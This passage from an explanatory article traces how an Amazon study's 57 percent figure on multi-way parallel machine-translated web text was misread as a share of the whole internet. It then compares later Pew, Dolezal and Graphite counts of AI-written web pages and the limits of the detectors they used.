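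The translation trade press was well placed to catch the error but made a related one. Slator's *Amazon Research on Machine Translated Web Content Data Quality LLM Training* correctly describes the corpus as groups of sentences that are translations of each other, and leaves out the 57.1 percent figure. But Slator wrote that machine-generated text makes up a "large fraction of the total web content" and omitted the abstract's next words, "in those languages", which refer to lower-resource languages.

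Amazon Science's page for the study's code doesn't mention the press coverage. Its heading, "The Web is Surprisingly Multi-Way Parallel", is calmer than the paper's title and names what the researchers counted, but it is still a claim about the web.

### The June 2024 revision

Thompson and colleagues did change the paper itself. The June version adds a limitations section, which gives the crawl dates, and a note on how long commercial machine translation has existed. It also limits the claim about lower-resource languages to those "where MT is available". This limit matters because Google Translate supported only 133 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages when Wong wrote about them. There is no sign that the press prompted any of these changes, and the conference requires a limitations section in every paper.

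The revision does not address the mistake about the denominator. The title stayed the same, and the table's caption still gave the multi-way parallel share as a share "of all sentences", so a reporter who opened the new version could misread the 57.1 percent as easily as in January. Thompson and colleagues presented the paper as a poster in Bangkok on 12 August, the same month the figure returned to the news.

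### Readers who tried to correct the figure

Two readers in Windows Central's forum objected to the article *Sam Altman indicated it's impossible to create ChatGPT without copyrighted material*. One wrote that the Amazon study had nothing to do with generative AI or model collapse, and wanted the site to remove it from the article. This reader also rejected the excuse that the article said "AI-generated or translated", because the 57 percent referred only to translation. The other pointed out that Google Translate had been around for almost two decades, and its neural version for eight years.

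They were right to separate translation from generative AI, but neither questioned what the 57 percent was a percentage of. Someone who accepted their corrections would have believed that software had translated 57 percent of the internet.

In another online discussion of the claim, a reader quoted the paper's key sentence, including both totals, and still could not tell whether the researchers had looked only at translated text. If a careful reader could not understand the sentence, the wording is partly to blame. Another commenter correctly explained that the 57 percent was a share of the text that existed in translation, but overlooked that one of the three or more languages may be the original's and that the researchers also relied on quality scores.

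One reader of the Vice story tried to correct others who had taken the study to be about low-resource languages only, but introduced a new error. This reader told them that 57 percent of all sentences on the internet appeared to be machine-translated, and that the other 43 percent might be too, because the researchers had just not found them in large groups. Both figures are shares of the study's corpus, and the reader mistook the 43 percent for the rest of the internet. They are the sentences found in exactly two languages, some of which were surely translated by software.

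In 2025, a writer who had gone back to the paper posted a longer attempt to explain it. The writer called the headline true but not that simple, and then stated that 57 percent of internet content consists of AI-generated translations. The writer had dropped the claim about chatbots but still wrongly gave the figure as a share of all internet content, and also counted every sentence in the large groups as machine output, including the human originals.

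The writer also said that 40 percent of this content was "Conversation and Opinion", which exists largely for advertising income. The exact figure, 40.1 percent, comes from a sample of English sentences in groups of eight or more languages. The corpus has 70 million groups that large, each with at most one English sentence, so the figure applies to at most 2 percent of the roughly 3.6 billion multi-way parallel sentences.

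### Counting pages that AI wrote

One participant in the discussion where a commenter had found the right denominator guessed that the 57 percent must refer to newly created content, because chatbots could hardly have written more in two years than people had put online in several decades. The guess was wrong about the Amazon study, but the reasoning was good. Researchers have since tried to measure how much new content is written by AI, using detectors, which are programs that have learned from examples how AI and human writing differ in word choice and sentence structure.

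The broadest count comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a detector called Open Pangram to check about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third.

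The rate also depends on who runs the site. In the first half of 2026 it was 9.4 percent for addresses ending in .com and 4.6 percent for .org, but only about 1 percent for .edu and .gov.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) set out to measure new material directly in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. The team, from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University, drew monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies, and used the oldest copy of each page. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded it if it had fewer than 100 words or was not in English, and ran the remaining paragraphs through Pangram v3, a commercial detector of AI-written text. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified as much as 35 percent of what the researchers call newly published websites as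 AI-generated or AI-assisted.

"Newly published" here means newly archived. An old page that the Archive first found in 2025 counted as new, which would make the share somewhat too low.

Graphite, a digital marketing agency, reported the highest share. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It kept only articles and listicles of at least 100 words and ran them through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Graphite calls an article primarily AI-generated when the detectors attribute most of its text to AI, as either author or assistant. These made up 35.9 percent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years. Since early 2025 the share has stayed around half.

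| Study | Pages in the denominator | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, collected in July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those published since ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived in the first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | Up to about 35% |
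| Graphite | English articles and listicles published since early 2025 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | About half |

### Why the shares differ

Most of the gap between 10 percent and a third comes from the age of the pages. A crawl collects pages from 2005 as well as pages from last week, and chatbots did not write the old ones. If 28 of every 100 pages in Pew's July sample were published after ChatGPT's release, and those 28 included all 10 pages with signs of AI, the share with such signs would be 10 percent for the whole sample and 36 percent for the newer pages.

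Graphite's share is higher still because publishers use chatbots most readily for articles and listicles, and the agency left out shop pages, forum threads and most other kinds of web page. Its AI-written share of new articles had passed 35 percent by late 2023. Dolezal and colleagues did not find that level among new pages of all kinds until 2025.

The periods differ too. Pew's newer pages go back to the end of 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing chatbot text, and those early months lower the average. A count of pages published in July 2026 alone would probably be higher than a third.

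All of these figures include text that a person wrote and a chatbot then reworked, so none of them counts only pages that AI wrote unaided. A writer who has a chatbot polish their English can be put in the same category as a content farm. The Decoder's *Misleading claims that most web content is now AI-generated* made a similar complaint about an unnamed study, probably an earlier report by Graphite, which counted a text as AI-generated if a detector flagged at least 51 percent of its words. The Decoder argued that such a count leaves out why someone published the text and who is responsible for it, which is a fair objection to the label "AI-generated" but not to the measurement.

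The studies are also less independent than they look, because all of them relied at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram. If its software tends to mistake a certain kind of human writing for AI writing, the error will raise every figure in the table. In Pew's samples from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of .com pages, and most of those must have been false alarms. An error of that size matters little for a finding of 10 percent, but it makes the 1 percent for .edu and .gov in 2026 barely distinguishable from noise.

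Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing Pangram v3, which made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. But the test used only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones at each length, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Pangram v3 also failed to recognise text from two of OpenAI's older models, so it may have missed some AI-written pages from before ChatGPT, when the researchers report that the share of such pages was zero. They consider this a minor problem, because few people used those models to write web pages.

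Some of Pew's evidence does not depend on a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. People pick up writing habits from what they read, so the trend cannot be converted into a share of AI-written pages, but it makes a large detector error less likely.

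### Why the later counts do not vindicate the headlines

Graphite's "about half" does not show that the 2024 headlines were right, or even early, because its closeness to their 57 percent is a coincidence. By Graphite's count, AI had mostly written nearly half of new English articles in November 2024, and a headline that month could have reported this. But the Amazon study could not have supported that claim, because it counted translations from before ChatGPT. In their review of earlier work, Dolezal and colleagues list the Amazon paper among studies of restricted parts of the internet, in this case translations.

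The headline was far off as a statement about the whole web at the time. In the second half of 2024, when Windows Central and Digital Trends were reporting 57 percent, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 4.7 percent of English .com pages and 2.1 percent of .org pages. A forum reader who wanted Windows Central to drop the study wrote that research had found "a mere 10-15%", but even that figure was too high for the whole web. The reader named no source, so the figure may have referred to a narrower set of pages.

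The later studies do not update the Amazon figure either. They cover only English, while the paper's strongest claim concerns languages such as Wolof and Xhosa. Their detectors are also not designed to find translations, although they may flag some by accident, now that people also use chatbots to translate. It is still unknown how much of the web is multi-way parallel today.

Later counts of AI-written pages provide a more suitable number for the worry about model collapse. Dolezal and colleagues argue that a share of 35 percent among new pages turns a theoretical risk into an "empirical concern" for companies that train models on fresh web text. They leave open whether models deteriorate when trained on text from a mixture of other companies' models, as they would be on the real web. The team also had people check factual claims from the sampled pages, and found no significant rise in errors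 as the share of AI text grew. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result does not support calling all AI text "sludge".

Coverage of Graphite's figure has meanwhile begun to omit that it refers to new articles. Francesco Agniellini, a lecturer in digital and data studies at Binghamton University, wrote about an earlier Graphite report for The Conversation. The picture caption has AI generating more than half of "new articles on the internet", but the text below it drops the word "new" and refers to more than 50 percent of "articles on the web".
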